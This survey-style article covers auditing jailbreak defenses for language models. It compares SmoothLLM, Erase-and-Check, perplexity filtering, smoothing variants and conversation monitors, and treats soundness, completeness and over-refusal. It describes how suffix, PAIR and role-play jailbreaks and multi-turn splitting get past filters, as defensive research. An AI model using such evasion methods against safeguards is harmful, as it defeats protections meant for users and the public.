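# Auditing jailbreak defenses for language models: soundness, completeness, transfer across attack surfaces, and effects against a baseline

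## Jailbreaks, defenses and what an audit asks

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse, for example instructions for building weapons. A jailbreak defense is a component or method added to a model to prevent this, such as a filter on its inputs, a step that rewrites the prompt, a monitor on the conversation, or further training. An audit tests whether the defense does what its designers claim, which attacks it stops, and how much it hinders people with harmless requests.

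### One request in two wordings

Suppose a publisher of detective novels runs a chatbot and trains it never to reveal who committed the murder. A reader asks for the murderer's name, and the model declines. The reader then asks for a confession letter written by the murderer ten years later. The model writes the letter and signs it with the murderer's name.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security, formalizes this pattern. An attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model M would refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends T(P) instead. The model returns R = M(T(P)). The attack succeeds if Judge(R, P) is true, meaning that the response fulfils the purpose of the original request. The judge gets P rather than T(P) because the transformation may have changed the wording past recognition.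 In the publisher example, the only test is whether the letter reveals the name.

The name and the letter are separate things to test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) calls the harmful outcome the hazard and the mechanism that elicits it the attack. A reader could use the confession letter to try to get any other secret, so test designers can pair every attack with every hazard.

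The model's first answer, the plain refusal, came from its own training. Developers usually produce such refusals by safety fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on additional data to make it safer, and the model keeps them wherever it is deployed. A defense here means something added on top of the model. The model and the defense together form the pipeline, which is what users interact with.

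Distinguishing the filter from the model matters because an attack has to get past both. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails (its term for defenses that inspect inputs or outputs without changing the model's weights), formally defines a successful attack as one where the guardrail returns "allow" and the judge finds the resulting response harmful. It therefore measures both the share of attacks that pass the guardrail and the share that end in a harmful response. If 100 attacks reach a pipeline, and the filter lets 40 through, the model might refuse 30 of those and answer 10. The filter has then missed 40 percent of the attacks, but only 10 percent have succeeded. If the same model with no filter also answers 10 of the 100, the filter has not reduced the number of successful attacks.

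### What a defense can do to an input

Surveys mostly classify defenses by the stage at which they act. Xu and colleagues list five stages: prompt filters, safety instructions, fine-tuning, interventions during generation, and response filters. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 papers on prompt security, divides the field into detection and mitigation. For an audit, it is probably more useful to ask what a defense can do to an input, because that determines which mistakes it can make.

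A gate either blocks an input or passes it on unchanged, so the model's response to a passed input is one it could have given without the gate. Some gates use the text of the prompt, while the detectors in *Beyond AUROC* (2026) use signals inside the model as it processes the prompt. A gate can err by blocking a harmless request or by passing an attack.

Transforming defenses change the input before the model answers. They may alter characters at random, mask words, or paraphrase. Many make several altered copies of the prompt and decide the outcome by majority vote. Because the model responds to the altered text, its output can become safer or more harmful. Hong and colleagues compared outputs prompt by prompt and found cases in which a defense turned a safe output into a harmful one.

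A conversation monitor reads the exchange so far after each turn and either halts it or lets it continue. Designers built monitors because an attacker can split a request across several messages that each look innocent. For example, the publisher's reader might ask about each suspect's alibi in turn without ever asking for the culprit's name.

An output filter reads the response and replaces it with a refusal if it finds harmful content. Any disguise in the prompt matters less because the filter inspects the answer itself. The drawback is that the model spends compute generating answers that no user will see.

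Safety training is awkward to audit because it changes the model itself. An auditor has no component to switch off and can only compare the model with its version before the training. Standing safety instructions, which an operator places before every conversation, fit the scheme badly because they add text to the input, but any effect they have comes through the model's own refusals.

Large developers combine several kinds of defense. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines defense-in-depth as using several independent safeguards, so that others still hold when one fails. The most robust safeguards tested for the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of frontier models, appear to come from more than a year of work on such layered defenses. Anthropic deployed its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI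 followed with layered defenses for ChatGPT Agent that July. To audit one layer, an auditor has to remove it and leave the rest running.

### The terms of measurement

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = number of attacks whose response the judge finds harmful ÷ total number of attacks

For a conversation of several turns, the whole conversation counts as one attack.

The judge is the person or program that decides whether a response counts as harmful. In most recent work it is another language model. Every failed attack that the judge wrongly marks as a success raises the ASR, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) showed that the choice of judge can change a study's conclusions. Harmless requests need a separate test, because there the judge must recognise refusals instead of harm. *DoubtProbe* (2026) therefore used two judges with different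 criteria and did not count a cautious answer as a refusal if it still helped the user.

In an audit, the baseline is the same model, with the same prompts, attack surface, settings and judge, but without the defense. Other researchers use the word differently. Maple and colleagues, for example, use it for a system's behaviour on plain, undisguised requests. Across their eight systems, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 percent on plain requests to 18.65 percent on disguised ones, and they call the difference of 7.57 points the Resilience Gap. Because their comparison removes the attack rather than the defense, a large Resilience Gap indicates that disguises work on a system, but not whether any filter inside the system is helping.

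A cell in a results table is one combination of model, defense and attack set, so six models and five defenses tested on one attack set make 30 cells. Hong and colleagues argue that a success rate never belongs to a defense alone. They attach each result to a configured combination of model, attack, defense, dataset and judge, and record the settings. Even that record may be incomplete. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) studies how much credit a guardrail deserves for the refusals around it. With the same attack, prompts and judge, one defense showed a significant benefit in either three of four cells or none, depending only on the text that filled an internal slot of the defense.

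An attack surface is a way of reaching the model, such as a single message, a conversation of several turns or an image. Maple and colleagues tested single text messages but not conversations, images or agents that use tools, so their figures apply only to single text messages.

### Audits and their neighbours

A benchmark gives many systems the same test so that people can compare them. The MLCommons benchmark, from an industry and university consortium, starts from 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards. It reports results for eleven attacks on eight open-weight systems (whose weights anyone can download) and ends by assigning grades. The consortium keeps the exact attacks secret, partly so that developers cannot train against them. The *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak its testers tried, while numerous universal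 jailbreaks worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Both comparisons are useful to someone choosing a system, but they test each system as a whole, so they don't isolate the contribution of a single defense.

Bengio and colleagues define red teaming as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. One working attack proves that a failure exists, but a search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Its result depends on who searched, for how long and with what tools, and it does not give a success rate for any defined class of attacks.

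A certificate is a mathematical proof that a defense meets some bound under certain conditions. A typical condition is that the attack is a string at the end of the prompt, up to a set number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). The bound covers every possible attack that meets the conditions, including ones nobody has thought of, which testing cannot guarantee. The proof gives no assurance against attacks that don't meet them.

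An audit starts from a stated claim about one defense, such as that a filter stops role-play attacks on a given model while blocking no more than one harmless request in a thousand. The auditor works out what must be true for the claim to hold, then measures it. Audits use prompts from benchmarks and attacks from red teams. If the defense has a certificate, the auditor also checks whether the operator's attackers meet its conditions, because the proof is of no use if they don't.

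### The design of "Breaking the Assumptions"

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) is the fullest recent example, and the one later sections discuss most often. It concerns people who run open-weight models on their own machines. These users lack the moderation and abuse detection of a hosted service, and any protection beyond the model's own refusals usually comes from a wrapper around the input that they choose during setup.

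Pratap and colleagues chose six defenses that work by different mechanisms and can be added to a stock model on one workstation. Three are transforming defenses that take a vote across altered copies of the prompt. SmoothLLM changes random characters, Self-Denoised Smoothing masks words and has the model fill them in, and Semantic Smoothing rewrites the prompt. Two are gates. Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of the prompt and runs a filter on the remainder, and Perplexity Filtering flags statistically unusual text. The sixth, Sequential Monitors, is a conversation monitor. Its published description does not specify how to combine evidence across turns, so Pratap and colleagues added a classical stopping rule, and their results apply to that version. The study did not cover output filters or safety training.

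The models were Gemma 4, DeepSeek-r1, Phi-4, Granite 4.1, OLMo-3.1 and Qwen 3.6, in versions of 14 to 35 billion parameters. The attacks came from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub, Discord and academic papers, and the researchers wrote some themselves. All are what the researchers call semantic jailbreaks, which use fluent, ordinary-looking language and contain no short string whose removal would make the attack fail. There are 100 single-turn prompts and a separate set of four-turn conversations for the monitor.

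| Condition | Kind of defense | Conversations per model | Records, all six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | none | 100 | 600 |
| SmoothLLM | transforming | 100 | 600 |
| Erase-and-Check | gate | 100 | 1,800 (three erasure depths) |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | transforming | 100 | 600 |
| Semantic Smoothing | transforming | 200 | 1,200 |
| Sequential Monitors | conversation monitor | 1,000 | 6,000 |
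| Perplexity Filtering | gate | 100 | 3,000 (five thresholds) |

The 13,800 records cover far fewer distinct prompts. The 3,000 records for Perplexity Filtering, for example, are 100 prompts on six models, scored at five thresholds. The baseline also covers only single-turn prompts, so there are no undefended results to compare with the monitor's conversations.

For each defense, the researchers wrote down the assumption it relies on and asked whether a semantic attack could satisfy it. They then predicted the pattern a violation would leave in the data, and they say they fixed these predictions before inspecting any results. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe content, served as the judge. Three human annotators checked a subset of its labels and settled disagreements by majority vote.

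The attackers in the study did not know which defense was in place, and nobody tuned prompts against it. Pratap and colleagues argue that if a defense fails against off-the-shelf prompts, the failure cannot be excused by saying it was built for more skilled attackers. That seems right, but a success under the same conditions would be weak evidence, because a real attacker can keep adjusting. Apart from counting the monitor's false alarms, the study also does not test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The models are mid-sized, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems. Maple and colleagues found a mean Resilience Gap of about 21 points for models of 31 billion parameters or fewer, far above their overall average, though they call this preliminary because they tested only three such models.

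### Four questions

Other recent work recommends reporting more than a single success rate. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) says a complete audit should include what the protected model actually produced and how much the defense blocks at a fixed limit on harmless traffic blocked by mistake. *Beyond AUROC* proposes reporting detection separately for each family of attacks, also under a strict limit on false alarms. Together with the need for a baseline and more than one attack surface, these recommendations leave an auditor with four questions.

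1. How often does the defense block harmless requests (its soundness)?
2. Which attacks, within the class that the claim covers, still get through (its completeness)?
3. Does a result measured on one attack surface hold on another (cross-surface transfer)?
4. Is the model safer with the defense than without it, on the same prompts and under the same judge (the effect against the baseline)?

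## Assumptions and guarantees: what a defense claims

A jailbreak defense works only if attacks have some property it can exploit. A filter for odd-looking text catches only attacks that look odd, and a defense that scrambles a prompt's characters stops only attacks that fail when scrambled. Some designers state this property as the condition of a theorem, while others leave readers to infer it. Auditors start by writing the property down, because it determines which attacks the defense could stop in principle.

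Most of the six defenses that Pratap and colleagues audited were designed with machine-made attacks in mind, above all GCG. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) searches for a string of text that makes a model comply when the string is appended to a harmful request. The string usually looks like gibberish. At the detective publisher, a reader using GCG would ask for the murderer's name and append the string, whereas the request for a confession letter is entirely in ordinary English.

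### SmoothLLM and the binomial vote

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that GCG strings are brittle. The unaltered strings succeeded 98 percent of the time against Vicuna and 51 percent against Llama 2. Some ways of randomly changing 10 percent of the characters in each string brought both rates below 1 percent.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the incoming prompt, changes q percent of the characters in each at random, and has the model answer every copy. A judge labels each answer, and the defense returns one of the answers with the majority label. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defense cannot detect whether there is an attack string or where it is.

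The guarantee needs a condition that the paper calls k-instability. A string that jailbreaks the model is k-unstable if the attack fails whenever k or more of its characters change, and still works whenever fewer do. The probability that the defense succeeds is then

DSP = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to t = N

where α is the probability that a single altered copy does not jailbreak the model, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. This is also the probability that a biased coin lands heads in at least half of N tosses. With ten copies and α = 0.7, the defense succeeds 95 percent of the time. With α = 0.3 it succeeds 15 percent of the time, half as often as a single copy would. The vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for one copy, so everything depends on α.

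Under k-instability, α is the probability that at least k of the random changes land in the attack string. The attacked Llama 2 prompts averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the string. At q = 10 percent the defense changes 16 characters, of which about nine hit the string on average. A string with k = 5 would nearly always break, and one with k = 12 seldom would. If m is the length of the prompt, m_S the length of the string and M the number of changed characters, the probability of exactly i hits is

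C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) ÷ C(m, M)

and α is the sum of these terms from i = k upwards, with a small correction for random replacements that happen to equal the original character. Anyone who programs this should be careful with the source. Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) in place of C(m_S, i), and Pratap and colleagues repeat it. With the Llama 2 lengths, those printed terms add up to about 0.00002 over all possible values of i, when probabilities have to add up to 1.

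*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) gives the correct version and also tests whether k-instability holds. As Kumarappan and Mehrotra changed more characters in attack strings against Llama 2 and Vicuna, attack success fell roughly exponentially and leveled off above zero. The original formula therefore overrates the defense when k or more characters change, because some attacks still succeed, and underrates it when fewer change, because some attacks already fail.

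Their revised assumption is that an attack survives k or more changes with probability at most ε. One of their fitted curves for Llama 2 gives ε = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013. An operator who tolerates ε = 0.05 needs k = 6, and by their calculation ten copies are then typically enough for the defense to succeed 95 percent of the time. On this curve, no number of changes gets ε below 0.013. The operator also has to estimate ε from known attacks, so the guarantee covers attacks like those in the sample rather than every possible string.

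### Erase-and-Check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents Erase-and-Check, a defense built on a safety filter that labels a prompt harmful or safe. The defense runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the defense blocks the prompt.

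Suppose an attacker appends 20 tokens of gibberish to a harmful request P, and d is at least 20. One of the shortened versions lacks exactly those 20 tokens, so it is identical to P. If the filter recognises P as harmful, the defense blocks the attack, whatever the 20 tokens were. The theorem states this as an average. For any appended string of up to d tokens, Erase-and-Check detects at least as large a share of the attacked prompts as the filter detects of the plain ones.

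Evaluating this guarantee doesn't require running an attack. Kumar and colleagues measured the filter on plain harmful requests from the widely used AdvBench collection. Llama 2, prompted to act as the filter, detected 92 percent of 520 requests, and a small classifier trained for the purpose detected all 120 requests it was tested on. Both figures are lower bounds on the detection rate for any adversarial string within the limit, even one designed with full knowledge of the defense.

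The method also extends to strings in the middle of a prompt and to tokens scattered through it, but the number of versions to check then grows very fast. With up to six scattered tokens, even the small classifier took 28 seconds per prompt. Each extra version also adds a chance of a false alarm on a harmless prompt.

The theorem requires the attack to contain a plain harmful request that the filter would flag on its own, plus at most d further tokens in the expected place. A request for the murderer's name followed by gibberish meets this condition, but the confession-letter request does not, because cutting words from its end only produces a shorter request for a letter, never a request for the name.

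### Defenses with no proof against jailbreaks

Self-Denoised Smoothing masks words (30 percent of them in the audit) and has the same model fill the gaps. Its proof covers the classification of film reviews and news items when an adversary swaps a limited number of words. For jailbreaks, it reports only test results. The defense relies on an unstated assumption that refilling the gaps removes the attack and keeps the meaning. That is plausible for gibberish, which a model would replace with something more fluent. But in a role-play prompt, as Pratap and colleagues point out, the 70 percent that remains visible largely determines the missing 30 percent, so the model is likely to reconstruct the attack.

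Semantic Smoothing instead rewrites the prompt, using seven operations: correcting spelling, changing verb tenses, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. A small trained network can choose among them for each prompt, and the outcome again depends on a vote. The method comes without a theorem and assumes that an attack depends on its exact wording and that a harmless request doesn't.

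Perplexity Filtering measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1)) ), summed over the n tokens

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The designers found that almost 90 percent of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000, far outside the range of normal prose, and set their threshold near that value. They also acknowledged that the method fails on prompts written by people, so fluent attacks are outside its stated scope.

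### The stopping rule in the conversation monitor

The stopping rule that Pratap and colleagues added to Sequential Monitors is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954:

G_i = max(0, G_(i−1) + ℓ_i), starting from G_0 = 0

The increment ℓ_i is positive if the score for turn i is more typical of harmful conversations than of harmless ones, and negative if it is less typical. The monitor halts the conversation when G reaches a threshold h. With h = 3, increments of −1, 2 and 1.5 give totals of 0, 2 and 3.5, so the monitor halts at the third turn. With increments of 0.3, −0.4, 0.5 and −0.2, the total never exceeds 0.5, so the monitor does not halt.

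Gary Lorden proved that, for a given limit on false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay. The proof assumes drift, meaning that the increments average below zero in harmless conversations and above zero once an attack begins. Only the auditors' rule depends on this assumption, not the published monitor. An attacker who splits a request into innocent-looking turns tries to keep the increments near zero, which would leave no drift to accumulate. Lorden's result is also asymptotic, so it describes what happens as false alarms become very rare and delays grow long, whereas the audit's conversations had four turns.

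### Broken guarantees and guarantees that do not apply

A theorem about a defense is broken if its conditions hold but the stated bound does not. For Erase-and-Check, this would mean that a harmful request the filter flags on its own gets through when at most d tokens are appended. Because the theorem follows directly from the procedure, the likely cause would be a programming error. If an attack succeeds without meeting the conditions, it is no evidence against the proof, though it may be evidence against a broader claim that the defense protects against jailbreaks in general.

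Published results don't always show why a defense with a guarantee let attacks through. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared their own defense with several older ones in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. Erase-and-Check reduced GCG's success rate to zero on Vicuna and Llama 2 but only from 19.4 to 10.3 percent on Qwen2.5, even though GCG appends a string to the request, which is the kind of attack the theorem covers. The filter may have missed some of the requests even without the added strings, or some strings may have been longer than d. Both explanations are consistent with the theorem, and an auditor could check them by running the filter on the plain requests and counting the tokens in each string.

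An auditor also can't predict how well a defense will work from a guarantee that doesn't apply. In the PAIR attack, one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. The resulting prompts are fluent, and none of the guarantees above covers them. Yet in tests on Vicuna by Lin and colleagues, defenses reduced PAIR's success rate from 98 percent to 52 percent with SmoothLLM, 22 percent with the stronger version of Semantic Smoothing, and 6 percent with Erase-and-Check, which also made answers to harmless requests much worse.

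Pratap and colleagues argue that rewriting a prompt while preserving its meaning logically cannot stop an attack that lies in the meaning. The PAIR results suggest that this claim is too strong. A summary can keep a prompt's harmful purpose and drop the story that disguised it, which may make the request easier to refuse. These results don't contradict the audit's measurements, because the audit used hand-written role-plays rather than PAIR prompts, and Vicuna is an old model. They do mean that the effect of rewriting on such attacks has to be measured rather than inferred from the theory.

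### What a unanimous vote certifies

For a defense that votes, an auditor can use the votes to estimate α for a single prompt. Suppose all N copies come back with the verdict "safe". If the true probability of a safe verdict were p, a unanimous result would occur with probability p^N. The usual lower bound on p is the value at which this probability is 2.5 percent (the lower end of a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval), which gives

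lower bound = (0.025)^(1/N)

When every copy is judged safe, the bound is 0.478 for five copies, 0.541 for six and 0.590 for seven. At least six copies are therefore needed to show that an altered copy is more likely than not to be safe. This minimum depends on convention, since a one-sided 5 percent error rate gives 0.549 with five copies. One dissenting vote also lowers the bound considerably at these sizes. Six safe verdicts out of seven give only 0.42, while nine out of ten still give 0.555.

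A bound above one half certifies, with the stated confidence, that most of the possible altered copies of this one prompt would get a safe verdict, and hence that a vote over a very large number of copies would come out safe. It does not certify that the judge's verdicts are correct, and many copies could still be harmful, up to 41 percent after a unanimous vote of seven. It also covers no other prompt, not even a light rewording. Extending it to rewordings requires an argument about how much the verdicts can shift when the prompt changes. Randomized smoothing, the method from image recognition that inspired SmoothLLM, has such an argument for small changes to an image, but a role-play written from scratch is not a small change to an existing prompt.

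This bound fits neither SmoothLLM nor Erase-and-Check very well, although Pratap and colleagues present it as part of the certificates for both. For SmoothLLM, Robey and colleagues calculate the success probability from an assumed k instead of from observed votes. Erase-and-Check blocks a prompt on a single flag, so it has no votes to count. The bound is more useful for checking, before an audit begins, whether a defense uses enough copies for a unanimous vote to clear one half. Semantic Smoothing ran with seven copies, which is enough, so its failures in the audit were not due to the number of copies.

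### Certified defenses in 2026

Researchers have continued to publish defenses with guarantees. The one by Lin and colleagues, DR-Smoothing, adds a repair step to SmoothLLM. It disrupts each copy by changing characters or words, then restores it to normal prose with the seven operations of Semantic Smoothing, and takes a vote on the answers. To guarantee that the defense refuses with probability at least 1 − ε, their theorem requires

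α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) ÷ 2N )

where α is now the probability that the model refuses a single altered copy. For ten copies and ε = 0.05, α has to be at least 0.887. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact vote formula gives the same 95 percent from an α of about 0.70.

The condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since a model that refuses almost every altered copy will refuse the majority of them. Whether a model does this depends on the attack, and nobody can measure α for an attack that doesn't exist yet. Lin and colleagues try to fill this gap by assuming that α grows with the amount of disruption at some minimum rate L, which they call a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant normally sets a maximum rate of change and doesn't guarantee a minimum, so L is one more assumption about attacks.

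The defense was tested against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. The success rates below are for the stronger version of the defense.

| Model | GCG, undefended → defended | PAIR, undefended → defended | AutoDAN-Turbo, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 95.2% → 0% | 98% → 20% | 80% → 38% |
| Llama 2 | 49.4% → 0% | 12% → 2% | 31% → 1% |
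| Qwen2.5 | 19.4% → 1.0% | 32% → 10% | 60% → 38% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | not tested | 56% → 12% | 64% → 31% |

These are large reductions, and the remaining 38 percent success rate does not contradict the theorem behind the defense's guarantee. For many of the AutoDAN-Turbo prompts, α must have been below the required level, so the guarantee did not apply.

The only adaptive attack was a version of PAIR aimed directly at the defended model, and it succeeded between 2 and 22 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues left out an adaptive GCG because GCG needs gradients and the defense is not differentiable. Robey and colleagues faced the same obstacle with SmoothLLM but still tested it by attacking a differentiable stand-in, and found the resulting strings no stronger than ordinary ones.

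*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a second certified defense of the year, called Certified Semantic Smoothing. It deletes random parts of the user's text, leaves the structural parts of the prompt intact, and trains the model to handle the gaps. On Llama 3, it cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2 to 1.2 percent. Despite the method's name, its certificate is based on text positions rather than meaning, and covers only variants that differ from a prompt in a limited number of positions. A role-play reworded for the same purpose can differ in nearly every position and so fall outside the certificate.

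### The assumption ledger

Pratap and colleagues call their list of assumptions and advance predictions an assumption ledger.

| Defense | What has to be true of the attack | Predicted pattern if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | It depends on a limited string that breaks after a few character changes | Attack success at or above the baseline, however many copies vote |
| Erase-and-Check | It is a plain harmful request plus at most d tokens at the end | Same attack success at every erasure depth; for each prompt, all shortened versions safe or all unsafe |
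| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Refilling masked words removes it | Results follow the model's own refusals, with added noise from a small vote |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording breaks it | Attack success at or above the baseline; votes nearly all one way for each prompt |
| Perplexity Filtering | Its text is statistically unusual | Almost no detections at any threshold |
| Sequential Monitors | Its turns raise the harmfulness score on average | Alarms that are rare, late or no better than chance |

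Writing the predicted patterns down in advance makes it harder to invent an explanation to fit the results. But a confirmed prediction is stronger evidence when it rules out more outcomes, and some of these predictions rule out few. If altered copies behave like the original, SmoothLLM should leave attack success at the baseline, but the prediction of "at or above" also allows a rise, which the theory gives no reason to expect. The prediction for Self-Denoised Smoothing is even looser. Attack success on Granite fell from 56 to 28 percent under that defense, a statistically clear improvement, and Pratap and colleagues still read the results as what their account predicts.

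### Two predictions and their rivals

The prediction for Erase-and-Check was more specific, and the results matched it exactly. The auditors erased 10, 30 and 50 percent of each prompt, on average about 40, 118 and 198 tokens. Attack success was 13.16 percent (79 of 600 conversations) at all three levels. Their explanation is that the intent of a role-play prompt is spread over the whole text, so no cut can isolate it.

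Other explanations could also account for the identical results at every depth. The models may have answered each prompt once, and the auditors may have reused those answers at every depth. Language models usually sample their answers with some randomness, so three fresh runs of 600 conversations would be unlikely to give 79 successes every time. Pratap and colleagues list three depths and a filter run for each erasure in their configuration, but they don't mention fresh answers there.

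The filter's own results also support this. It classified every shortened version as unsafe in 283 of the 1,800 records. Each pairing of a prompt and a model contributes three records, one per depth, so this count would be a multiple of three if the verdicts were the same at every depth. Since 283 is not a multiple of three, the verdicts changed with depth for at least one prompt, even though the number of successful attacks stayed the same.

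Another rival explanation is that the filter never blocks anything. Of the 283 records, 91 were successful jailbreaks, which the auditors count as misses. Under the published procedure, a single flag blocks a prompt. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the text, the defense detected these attacks, and their success suggests that detection did not affect the model's answers.

The auditors' corpus contained only fluent attacks. To separate the explanations, they could add a control made of plain harmful requests that end in gibberish of known length, and run it through the same pipeline. If the filter works and the answers are fresh, attack success on those prompts should fall once the erasure is as long as the gibberish. If it does fall while success on role-plays stays flat, that would be good evidence for the auditors' explanation.

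Perplexity Filtering detected nothing in 3,000 records, again as predicted. These records come from only 100 prompts, and a prompt that doesn't cross the lowest of the five thresholds can't cross the other four. If the detector also scores a prompt the same way regardless of which model will answer it, the result amounts to 0 detections in 100 prompts, which is compatible with a true detection rate of around 3 percent.

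A detector that cannot fire would also give zero detections. The audit used a token-ratio detector with a ten-token window and thresholds from 2 to 10, a different scale from the formula's threshold near 1,000, and the auditors ran no GCG string through it to check that it worked. A filter that never fires should also leave attack success unchanged. With this one, attack success fell from 24 to 11 percent on Phi-4 and rose from 0 to 5 percent on Gemma, so something other than the detector must have differed between the runs. The auditors also mention 803 records that a token-ratio heuristic filtered without any above-threshold signal, which is hard to reconcile with zero detections.

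The claim about perplexity is still probably right, because Lin and colleagues ran what amounts to the missing control. Their perplexity filter reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 95.2 percent to zero, so the filter worked. But it reduced PAIR's success rate only from 98 to 96 percent and left AutoDAN-Turbo's unchanged at 80 percent. The explanation for Erase-and-Check has no such support. In the same tests, Erase-and-Check was the most effective defense against PAIR on Vicuna, even though PAIR's prompts are fluent and contain no gibberish to remove.

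## Soundness: does the defense leave harmless requests alone?

A filter that labels every prompt harmful would satisfy the theorem behind Erase-and-Check because it detects every attack, but it would also reject every harmless prompt. None of the guarantees described so far limits how often a defense interferes with harmless requests, so an auditor has to measure that separately.

### Two opposite meanings of the word

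Soundness here means the degree to which a defense leaves harmless inputs alone. The term comes from logic, where a proof system is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every truth. If a flag is treated as the statement "this input is an attack", a perfectly sound defense never flags a harmless input, and a perfectly complete one flags every attack.

Pratap and colleagues use "sound" to mean that a defense has no false positives. In program analysis, which checks software for errors, the word usually means that a tool misses no error of the kind it looks for, however many false alarms it raises. The tool is meant to establish that a program is free of such errors, so the mistake it must avoid is a false all-clear. By that usage, a filter that blocks everything is perfectly sound. Readers who see a defense called "sound" elsewhere should check which kind of mistake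 the word rules out.

### False positives, precision and over-refusal

Two different rates describe false alarms:

false positive rate = harmless inputs flagged ÷ all harmless inputs

precision = attacks flagged ÷ all inputs flagged

A defense that never flags a harmless input has a false positive rate of zero and a precision of 100 percent. Once it flags some harmless inputs, the two measures can differ widely. Suppose a defense receives 10,000 harmless requests and 100 attacks, and flags 100 of the harmless requests and 90 of the attacks. Its false positive rate is 1 percent, but its precision is only 47 percent. If the number of attacks falls to 10 and the defense flags 9 of them, precision drops to 8 percent while the false positive rate stays the same. Precision therefore depends on the mix of traffic as well as on the defense. It matters most to whoever reviews the alarms. The false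 positive rate is the relevant measure for users with harmless requests, and Wang and colleagues use it to measure the burden a guardrail places on them.

The model behind a gate also refuses some harmless requests, so the gate's flags account for only some of the refusals users see. If a gate blocks 5 of 100 harmless requests and the model refuses 4 of the other 95, the gate's false positive rate is 5 percent and the pipeline's over-refusal rate is 9 percent. If the model alone would have refused 6 of the 100, the gate has added only 3 refusals.

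Transforming defenses don't flag anything, so an auditor has to count refusals by the whole pipeline. This count can still miss some of the harm to harmless requests, since a model may answer a scrambled prompt badly without refusing it. Pratap and colleagues note that SmoothLLM's published results include a measurable loss of quality on harmless prompts.

### Ordinary and borderline requests

All of these rates except precision have harmless inputs in the denominator, and measuring precision requires a realistic proportion of harmless inputs. A collection of attacks alone, however large, can't be used to measure any of them.

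Harmless inputs also differ in difficulty. At the detective publisher, a question about delivery times is ordinary. "Who murdered Julius Caesar?" is borderline because it looks like the questions the chatbot must refuse, even though answering it would not give away a plot. Ordinary requests show how often a defense will block users by mistake, and borderline ones show which kinds of harmless request it blocks.

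The difference can be large. *0%, 45%, or 99%* tested three gates on 100 harmful prompts, 100 borderline prompts that other researchers had selected for difficulty, and 100 prompts that the paper treats as ordinary.

| Gate | Harmful prompts blocked | Borderline prompts blocked | Ordinary prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 76 | 14 |

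The share of harmful prompts a gate blocks, minus the share of harmless prompts it blocks, gives a rough measure of how well it tells them apart. WildGuard scores slightly higher than Llama Guard 3 when the harmless prompts are ordinary (87 points against 80) but far lower when they are borderline (22 against 71). An audit that used only one kind of harmless prompt could therefore favor either gate, depending on which kind it used.

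Neither column predicts results in a real service. The paper calls the borderline set a worst case, and the "ordinary" prompts may also be harder than what most people type, because they come from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that resemble unsafe ones.

Samples of 100 are also small for this purpose. One flag in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2 to 5.4 percent. An auditor would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no flags to support a claim that a gate blocks at most one harmless request in a thousand.

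### Over-refusal test sets

XSTest and OR-Bench are the two best-known collections of borderline prompts. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, so that a model can't do well by reacting to the form of a question. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look like unsafe instructions, across ten sensitive categories.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training safer models, measures refusals of harmless requests in a typical way. It uses 962 manually filtered prompts from OR-Bench and 214 safe prompts from XSTest. A language model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count toward the refusal rate. The paper reports the average of the two sets' rates, so each XSTest prompt has more than four times the weight of an OR-Bench prompt.

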